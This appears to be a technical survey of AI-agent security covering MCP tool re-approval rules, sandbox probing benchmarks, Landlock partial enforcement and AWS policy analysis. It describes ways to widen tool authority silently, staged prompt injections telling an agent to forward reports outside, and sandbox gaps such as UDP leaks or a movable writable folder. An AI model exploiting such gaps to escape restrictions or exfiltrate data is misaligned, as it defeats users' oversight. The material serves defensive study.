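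By default, the client treats every argument as carrying authority, so a server can't avoid a question by giving an argument a harmless-sounding name. An administrator can reduce these questions by labelling particular arguments harmless, but the labels must come from the client's side.

Step 3 uses the server's own hints about its tools only as a reason to ask an extra question. The hints also have cautious defaults. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a client should assume that a tool with no hints can change data, may be destructive and may reach outside systems.

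Step 5 is needed because checking arguments one at a time can miss a new combination. For example, a schema might require either an item's ID or its full path, so a valid call can omit one but not both. If an update drops this requirement, a call can omit both and leave the server to choose the item. Checking each argument separately would find no change, because each could already be omitted. The client asks the user about such cases instead of trying to analyse them. These questions may become more common, because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) allows tool schemas, which servers write in JSON Schema, to use every keyword in its 2020-12 version.

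The last condition in step 6 prevents a developer from adding authority in two stages. One update could allow arguments that the schema doesn't list, and a later one could list an argument for a web address that receives data. The later update wouldn't appear to add authority because the schema already accepted any argument, so the client has to ask about the first update.

### Faults in the comparison

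Step 7 is difficult because no program can compare every pair of schemas. Ameur and colleagues used an existing checker, jsonsubschema, which gave a wrong answer on 4 of their 17 test cases. If an argument had been restricted to "false" and an update also allowed "true", the checker could report that nothing had widened. They fixed this case and added a random search for counterexamples whenever the checker reports that a changed schema is no wider.

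The search can take up to two seconds for each comparison. Deciding on one changed tool took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 10.5 seconds, and calls to the server waited during that time. After the decision, the client's checks add about half a millisecond to each call.

Ameur and colleagues tested the re-approval rule on 600 generated schema changes, each small enough to check exhaustively. Of these, 330 added authority, and the version of the rule they had submitted for conference review kept the approval without asking again for 27 of them. In 24 of those 27 cases, the update had removed an argument that was required or had a default, like dry_run in the example. After they fixed this fault and the other one behind the misses, the rule missed none of the 330, and none of 333 in a second set.

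The same generator produced the second set, so it could miss the same cases as the first. This risk is realistic because the separate program that audited the rule's decisions on real servers had originally overlooked removed arguments too. Ameur and colleagues also disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, drafted the paper's text and helped write its code, and that they checked the results themselves. The code matters more than the text because an error in it could change the counts. They have published the code and data, so others can repeat the analysis.

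A separate proof shows that if each update in a series adds no authority to the previous version, the whole series adds none. Ameur and colleagues checked the proof with Coq, a program for verifying proofs. The proof assumes that each comparison between versions is correct.

### Updates to 39 servers

Ameur and colleagues measured how often real updates add authority by installing past releases of MCP servers and requesting each release's list of tools. Their sample covered January 2025 to September 2026 and included official reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded servers from other developers. They took at most 20 releases of each server. Of the 657 releases they tried, 604 responded, from 39 servers.

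Tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times between consecutive releases. Of these changes, 580 were compatible with old calls, and 412 of those 580 widened the schema in some way. In 129 cases, for example, a tool began to accept arguments that its schema didn't list.

The figure of 412 counts every widened argument as carrying authority, though many were probably harmless. To find the more serious cases, Ameur and colleagues used a program that detects suspicious argument names, which flagged 84 compatible changes. They then judged a set of arguments by hand, confirming 66 of the 84 changes and finding 10 that the program had missed. At least 76 of the compatible changes therefore added or widened an argument that carries authority.

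Two of the rule's three designers labelled 176 arguments separately, without seeing the program's answers, and the third settled the disagreements. The first two agreed on 84% of the arguments, and most of the disagreements arose because one of them had answered "unsure" about borderline cases. Since all three had designed the rule, it would be useful to have people outside the project repeat the labelling. The comparison still gives a good reason not to rely on names, because a quarter of the arguments the program flagged did not carry authority, and the program found at most 60% of the arguments that did.

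All 84 changes flagged as serious came from six third-party servers, and two of these accounted for 62. One, a server for automating mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The other, an error-tracking server, added a choice of regional address to 15 tools. None of the official servers had a flagged change.

The sample was not random, and it left out servers that run on the web or don't work without a real account. The results show that popular servers do add authority in compatible updates, but not how often this happens across all MCP servers. A user of the official servers might never see a serious case, while a user of the phone server would have seen dozens in one update.

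### How many questions each rule would ask

Ameur and colleagues applied several re-approval rules to the same releases and counted how often each would ask the user about an existing tool:

| When the client asks again | Questions | What it accepts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | No change to the definition |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | Changes to descriptions and titles |
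| SchemaCaps, with every argument treated as carrying authority | 645 | Descriptions, titles and narrower schemas |
| Old calls might fail | 617 | All 412 compatible widenings |
| SchemaCaps, with arguments labelled by name | 413 | Widenings that the name-based program misses |

Prompting the user about every schema change is simple and catches every widening, but it nearly doubles the number of prompts. The compatibility rule produces about as many prompts as SchemaCaps, but mostly for different changes. It would prompt the user about 617 changes, 394 of which SchemaCaps accepts without a prompt because they add no authority, though they might break old calls. SchemaCaps prompts the user about the 412 compatible widenings, which the compatibility rule accepts.

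An even simpler rule would keep the approval whenever the old schema accepted every call that the new one accepts. This rule would result in 693 questions, more than with SchemaCaps, and would still miss cases like the removal of dry_run because it doesn't take effective values into account.

All of these rules also require approval for each of the 907 new tools, which would bring the total to 1,552 approval prompts under SchemaCaps and 1,524 under the compatibility rule. The choice between these two rules would therefore make little difference to the total for someone who uses a server that often adds tools.

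Ameur and colleagues did not test the rule on users, and they warn that people may say yes without thinking if they are asked 645 questions over 21 months. Clients could ask fewer questions by combining those about the same change. For example, the phone server's two new file-path arguments produced 37 questions because each tool was counted separately, but a user could reasonably answer them all at once.

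### What clients did in September 2026

Ameur and colleagues also examined how eight existing products respond when a tool starts accepting a wider range of input after approval. They built a test server that changed its file-reading tool during a session. The new version dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address, but kept the same name and description.

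They ran four of the products against this server, read the source code of another, and relied on documentation for three:

| Product | Evidence | Response to a wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript library | Test and source code | Uses the new schema |
| MCP's Python library | Test and source code | Uses the new schema |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Uses the new schema, with an optional check for changes |
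| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the approval, which depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Loads the new schema and matches rules by tool name |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | Gives no warning if the description is unchanged |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| Cursor | Documentation | Could not be determined |

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined prompted users for approval again when an update added arguments to an approved tool. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor doesn't describe a check for such changes, but either product could have one.

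The result is most worrying for VS Code and Claude Code, because people use them directly and set approvals in them. The three libraries are for building other applications, so it is less clear that they should ask users anything. An application built with one of them could make the comparison itself.

According to Vercel's release notes, the Vercel AI SDK lets developers fingerprint each tool when they first decide to trust it and compare that fingerprint with those of later versions. The application must store the fingerprints and decide how to respond to a change. Code published by Socket shows that the fingerprint covers the tool's description, input schema and title, and the comparison reports only which tools were added, removed or changed. An application that asked the user about every reported change would therefore behave like the rule in the table that produced 2,004 questions.

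### Changes behind the same schema

A server can change what a tool does without changing its schema. For example, a tool that sends a report to a team could start sending a copy elsewhere while the name and arguments shown to the client stayed the same. In staged tests by Ameur and colleagues, a change of this kind succeeded under every rule, including SchemaCaps and the strictest rule, which triggers a prompt for any change to the definition.

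SchemaCaps blocked the staged attacks that depended on a visible widening. In these tests, a message told the agent to forward reports to an outside address, and an update had given the tool an argument that made this possible. The agent was a script that always obeyed the message. Because the client's decision doesn't depend on how the agent chose the call, the tests show whether the client would stop the same call from a real language model, but not how often a model would obey the message. Ameur and colleagues also applied the rule to six widenings from real servers, including the shell argument, and it suspended the tool each time.

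The rule offers less protection if a schema accepts unlisted arguments from the start. Many do, because a JSON Schema allows extra arguments unless its author forbids them. Model Context Protocol's example weather tool has such a schema. A server might ignore an extra argument in one version and act on it in the next. By the study's definition, the change adds no authority because the old schema already accepted the argument, but the tool can now do something it couldn't do before.

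A client could reduce this problem by refusing arguments that weren't listed when the user approved the tool, even if the schema allows them. This would break tools that need free-form arguments, and it would not help if the server changed what a listed argument does. To limit the harm from hidden changes, the user still has to restrict the server itself, including the credentials it holds.

### Browser extensions

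Browsers have dealt with a similar problem for years, because extensions also update automatically. If a new version of an extension requires more access than the user has granted, Chrome disables it until the user accepts the additional permissions. Chrome decides whether access has increased by comparing the warnings it would show for the new permissions with those for the permissions already granted, according to *Extension Permissions*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

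Chrome compares warnings, so it can ignore some added permissions. Some have no warning because Chrome considers them fairly harmless, such as permission to store data, and others are already covered by broader permissions. For example, an extension that can read browsing history can already work out which sites the user visits most, so adding permission to list those sites doesn't disable it. Android's permission groups go further, because one group can cover quite different kinds of access.

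If an extension drops a permission and a later version requires it again, Chrome also doesn't ask users who already approved it to approve it again. SchemaCaps would ask in the equivalent case. When an update removes an optional argument with no default, SchemaCaps adopts the narrower schema, so the argument counts as new if it returns. This produces more prompts but more closely matches what the user last had.

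The browser's advantage over an MCP client is that it enforces the permissions it compares. An extension can't use a protected browser function without the required permission, even if its developer changes the code. An MCP schema limits only the arguments in a call, not what the server's code does with them.

Developers can lose many users when a browser disables their extension. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that required permission to change websites' access to features such as cookies, the camera and the microphone. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change. The extension lost 50,000 users in a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. Some of those users may have had good reason to refuse such a broad permission, so the loss doesn't mean Chrome was wrong to ask.

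It gives developers a reason to request more access than they need in the first version, as Android developers often did before Android 6.0. If clients adopted a rule like SchemaCaps, MCP developers could do the same by publishing schemas that accept unlisted arguments from the start. A client could remove this incentive by refusing unlisted arguments.

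## Testing a sandbox's actual limits before the agent starts

Before letting an agent into a sandbox, a tester can start the sandbox, attempt some forbidden actions inside it, and confirm that they fail. This is a more direct check than reading a tool's schema, which describes the calls a server accepts, or the sandbox's settings file, which describes the access it should allow. Neither proves what the agent will be able to do. The tests that read Linux's memory map did something similar for one piece of memory, and a benchmark from August 2026 checks a whole sandbox this way.

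A sandbox's actual limits can differ from its settings in something as basic as whether it has a network connection. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations in which environments that were supposed to be isolated had access to the real internet.

### Three kinds of probe

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how well coding agents work under the kinds of restrictions that companies place on their computers. They tested each agent at three levels. At the first, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. At the second, it ran as an ordinary user. The third level, based on security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had restrictions of three kinds:

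| Area | Restriction at the strictest level |
|---|---|
| Network | Connections only through a proxy, which allows 205 domains and the agent provider's own address |
| Files | Changes only in the project folder, temporary folders and the agent's own settings and cache folders |
| Privileges | No administrator rights and no way to obtain them |

Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they learned of them only from ordinary error messages. Before each agent started, the benchmark ran a set of probes to test every restriction:

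- Direct probes attempt each forbidden operation and confirm that it fails.
- Adversarial probes try to get around a restriction, for example from a child process, and confirm that this fails too.
- Enablement probes attempt permitted operations and confirm that they still work.

Direct probes alone can miss gaps in a sandbox. For example, systemd's old memory filter would have blocked a test call to mprotect but allowed the same change through pkey_mprotect.

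Enablement probes detect false alarms and help interpret the results of direct probes. A connection to a forbidden domain can fail because the proxy refuses it or because the whole network is down. If a connection to an allowed domain succeeds at the same time, the network is working and the proxy probably caused the failure.

The probes must also run under the same conditions as the agent. In this benchmark, the firewall rule applies only to the agent's user account, so a connection attempted from another account would test different permissions. The benchmark removes the probes' temporary files before the agent begins so that the agent can't find clues about its limits in them.

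### Stopping when a check fails

If a required probe fails, Davidovich and colleagues discard the attempt as an infrastructure error and start again in a fresh sandbox. They don't count the failure against the agent, which hasn't started yet. If they kept the run, they couldn't interpret its result. The agent might solve a task by doing something that a missing restriction should have blocked, and the benchmark would record a success under a policy that wasn't in force. Or the agent might fail because an operation the policy permits didn't work.

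The run also stops if the benchmark can't set up a restriction, which is called failing closed. By default, Claude Code instead shows a warning and continues when its sandbox can't start. A developer at the keyboard can read that warning and decide what to do, but in an unattended run there may be nobody to see it until the agent has finished.

When a system fails closed, a faulty probe can stop a sandbox that works correctly. Starting a fresh sandbox helps only if the problem was temporary. If the configuration is wrong, every replacement will fail the same way, though this makes the fault hard to overlook. Davidovich and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed a probe, so readers can't tell from their results how often a sandbox's actual limits differed from its configuration.

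The result of a successful probe goes out of date if the restrictions change after the agent starts. The benchmark guards against such changes by running the proxy under an administrator account that the agent can't use. Child processes inherit every restriction, so the agent can't escape them by starting another program.

### What the restrictions cost

Davidovich and colleagues gave 12 coding agents the 89 command-line tasks in a collection called Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs of each task at each level. Each agent was a language model combined with software to run it, such as Claude Code or Codex. All 12 solved fewer tasks at the strictest level than without restrictions, and all 12 cost more to run. These four show the range:

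| Model | Solved without restrictions | Solved at the strictest level | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | 16% |

Of the 12 agents, the one with Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest increase in cost. The one with Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success. With only three runs per task, small differences between agents mean little.

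Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required changes to protected folders, and one needed a file from a blocked website. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Of that 7.4-point drop, 5.6 points had already appeared at the second level, where the agents had lost only their administrator rights.

The agents rarely gave up when something failed. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that produced wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. In restricted runs of two tasks, 100 runs each, almost all the extra work went into building workarounds, such as compiling tools from source.

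A company could estimate much of this drop in success before using an agent. Davidovich and colleagues ran the reference solution supplied with each task under the strictest policy, which was in effect a large enablement probe. The solutions still worked for 50 tasks, and the agents' success rate on these barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). For another 32 tasks, the researchers had to write new solutions that complied with the policy, and the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

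Records of refused operations also give some evidence that the restrictions were in force. Agents without restrictions had no refusals, and at the second level all 482 refusals concerned privileges, as expected. At the strictest level, about a third of the runs with complete records (675 of 2,051) had at least one refusal. But a forbidden operation that succeeds leaves no refusal, so these records can't replace the probes.

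Task results are an even worse guide to what an agent could reach. In 13 runs, agents passed the task that needed a file from the blocked website. In the run Davidovich and colleagues describe in detail, the website refused the request, but the model still submitted the exact answer, possibly from memory. Someone judging the sandbox by the score might have concluded that the network block had failed.

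The benchmark measures how much restrictions hinder an agent, but not how well they protect anyone. Even the strictest level adds no limits on reading files, so a sandbox could pass every probe and still let an agent read a password that its account has permission to read.

### Partial enforcement in Landlock

On some computers, the operating system can't enforce everything the sandbox's developer wants. This can happen with Landlock, the Linux feature that early versions of Codex used to restrict file access. A program uses Landlock to restrict itself and any programs it starts. Its developers have added new kinds of restriction over several years, as Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, sets out by interface version:

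| Landlock version | Examples of what it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on reading, writing, creating and running files |
| 3 | Limits on shortening or emptying files |
| 4 | Limits on TCP, the protocol behind most web connections |
| 8 | A way to restrict all of a program's threads at once |
| 10 | Limits on UDP, a simpler network protocol |
| 12 | Limits on individual administrator powers |

Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach. The program checks which Landlock version the kernel supports, removes any unsupported restrictions from its request, and applies the rest. This protects users as far as their kernel allows, but the effective permissions may be wider than the developer intended. On versions 1 and 2, for example, a process without write permission for a file may still be able to erase its contents, because emptying a file doesn't require that permission. On versions 4 to 9,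 a process with no TCP access can still send data over UDP.

In the formula e = T(r, s), the kernel version is part of s. The program removes some of the restrictions the developer asked for before it sends the request to the kernel, which correctly enforces what it receives. The call succeeds, so checking for an error isn't enough to detect the missing restrictions.

A library for the programming language Rust, which handles these versions automatically, reports the outcome as one of three statuses. Landlock's *RulesetStatus* defines them as follows:

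- **FullyEnforced:** the kernel enforces every restriction the program requested.
- **PartiallyEnforced:** it enforces only some of them.
- **NotEnforced:** it doesn't support Landlock or the requested features.

The library uses best effort by default, and a program can continue normally with any of these statuses. For example, sandboxec is a small tool that runs a command under Landlock. According to its *kernel compatibility* documentation, best-effort mode skips the network rules on Linux 5.15 and runs the command with no restrictions on Linux 5.10.

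A program's response to the status should depend on why it needs the sandbox. Landlock's *lib.rs* advises ordinary applications to check only that no error occurred, and optionally to tell users that the sandbox is incomplete. Landlock's documentation also warns against changing a program's behaviour based on how much the system supports. This advice makes sense for a trusted program, such as a document viewer that limits itself in case a file is malicious. Its users are better off with some protection than none, and they would gain little if the viewer exited instead.

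The advice fits less well when a program starts an AI agent that the user doesn't fully trust. The user may have let the agent run without approval prompts only because it was sandboxed. The program should read the status and stop unless the kernel has fully enforced the requested restrictions or another layer, such as a container, covers the missing ones. Sandboxec likewise suggests failing immediately in critical uses. The Rust library lets developers mark some restrictions as required and leave others on best effort.

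Landlock's option to restrict all of a program's threads is worth testing this way. Before version 8, Landlock could restrict only the calling thread and anything it started afterwards. In best-effort mode on an older kernel, the library silently drops the option, so the program's other running threads remain unrestricted.

"Fully enforced" also refers only to what the program requested. Landlock leaves newer restrictions off unless a program requests them, so a system update doesn't break existing software. A program written for Landlock version 3 can therefore receive the "fully enforced" status on a new kernel while its network access remains unrestricted. Landlock also doesn't apply its file limits to files the program opened before restricting itself, and it can't yet restrict some operations, such as changing a file's permissions.

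A list of permissions can be misleading too. Salaün warns that a process may appear to hold an administrator power that Landlock won't let it use, and that only attempting the operation shows whether the policy allows it. Relying on the list would then cause a false alarm, because it overstates the process's access.

### Comparing policies with Zelkova

Probing tests one operation at a time, but some questions concern every possible request. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses to answer such questions without sending any requests. Zelkova compares two access policies and determines whether the first allows anything that the second forbids.

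An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources. A request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova translates both policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula true.

One of the paper's examples concerns a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets anyone read any file in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Some of the possible requests are:

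| Who | File | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Exam | Allows | Allows |
| Student | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Assistant | Exam | Allows | Allows |
| Assistant | Answers | Allows | Allows |
| Student | Class list | Refuses | Allows |
| Stranger | Answers | Refuses | Allows |

To test whether Y allows every request that X allows, the solver searches for a request that X allows and Y denies. Y denies students' requests to read the answers in the course folder, but X denies these too. The requests that X does allow are all to read files in that folder, and Y also allows them. No counterexample exists, so Y allows every request that X allows.

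The reverse is false, because Y lets a stranger read the answers and X doesn't. If the university had written X as the limit and someone proposed Y as the new policy, this comparison would show that Y exceeds the limit.

Zelkova can also find access that results from a missing value. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy appears to accept messages from only one source. But the policy checks the source only if the request specifies one, so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly reports that the queue is open to the world.

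In a sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, fast enough to check a policy whenever someone changes it. If it can't interpret part of a policy or runs out of time, it returns "unknown". A security check should treat that answer as a failure, since otherwise a complicated policy could pass without being analysed. Amazon later built IAM Access Analyzer, a permission-auditing service, on Zelkova, according to HCSS's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020).

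### What probes and analysis can miss

Probing checks only the requests that are tried. In the university example, a tester who tried only requests from students and assistants for the exam and the answers would get the same results under both policies. The policies differ only when a stranger makes a request or someone asks for another file. Zelkova finds this difference because it checks every request the policies could receive.

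A probe can also test the rule as written and miss what the administrator cares about. The strictest level in *Permission Denied* blocked the main download site for packages in the R programming language. In one task, agents tried the site, were refused, and eventually found the package they needed on an allowed site. The block worked, and the policy permitted the download from the other site. But if an administrator had blocked the main site to keep that package out, the policy would have failed at that purpose even with every probe passing.

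Analysis covers only what its model contains. Zelkova models AWS policies, but a policy doesn't determine who belongs to the "students" group or whether an assistant copies the answers to a public website. A model can also be wrong about the software. Analysing the empty allowlist in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime from its documentation would have led someone to conclude that commands had no network access, but attempting a single connection would have shown that they did.

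An administrator can combine the two methods, using analysis to check that a policy stays within its intended limits and probes to check that the software enforces it. For most agent sandboxes, however, someone would first have to write a precise model of how the settings combine, and that model could contain the same mistakes as the sandbox's own code.

Both methods also examine permissions at one moment, although permissions can change. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied whether a right could "leak", meaning that a sequence of permitted steps could give it to someone who didn't have it before. They described a system as a table of who holds which rights over which objects, with commands that can change the table. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user permission to read it.

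"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every system, whether its commands could ever leak an access right, meaning grant it where it was not already held. The commands can be complex enough to imitate any computer program, and they can be set up to leak a right exactly when that program stops. A procedure that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any program will stop, which mathematicians had already shown to be impossible.

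The result doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that a procedure for finding the answer exists if each command makes only one basic change to the table. The result is also consistent with Zelkova, which compares two fixed policies and doesn't predict how people might change them.

The simplest way to keep an initial check valid for an agent's whole run is to prevent anyone, including the agent, from changing the restrictions during that run. In the Codex fault, the model could move its writable folder with each command, so a check before the session would have tested only the first folder.
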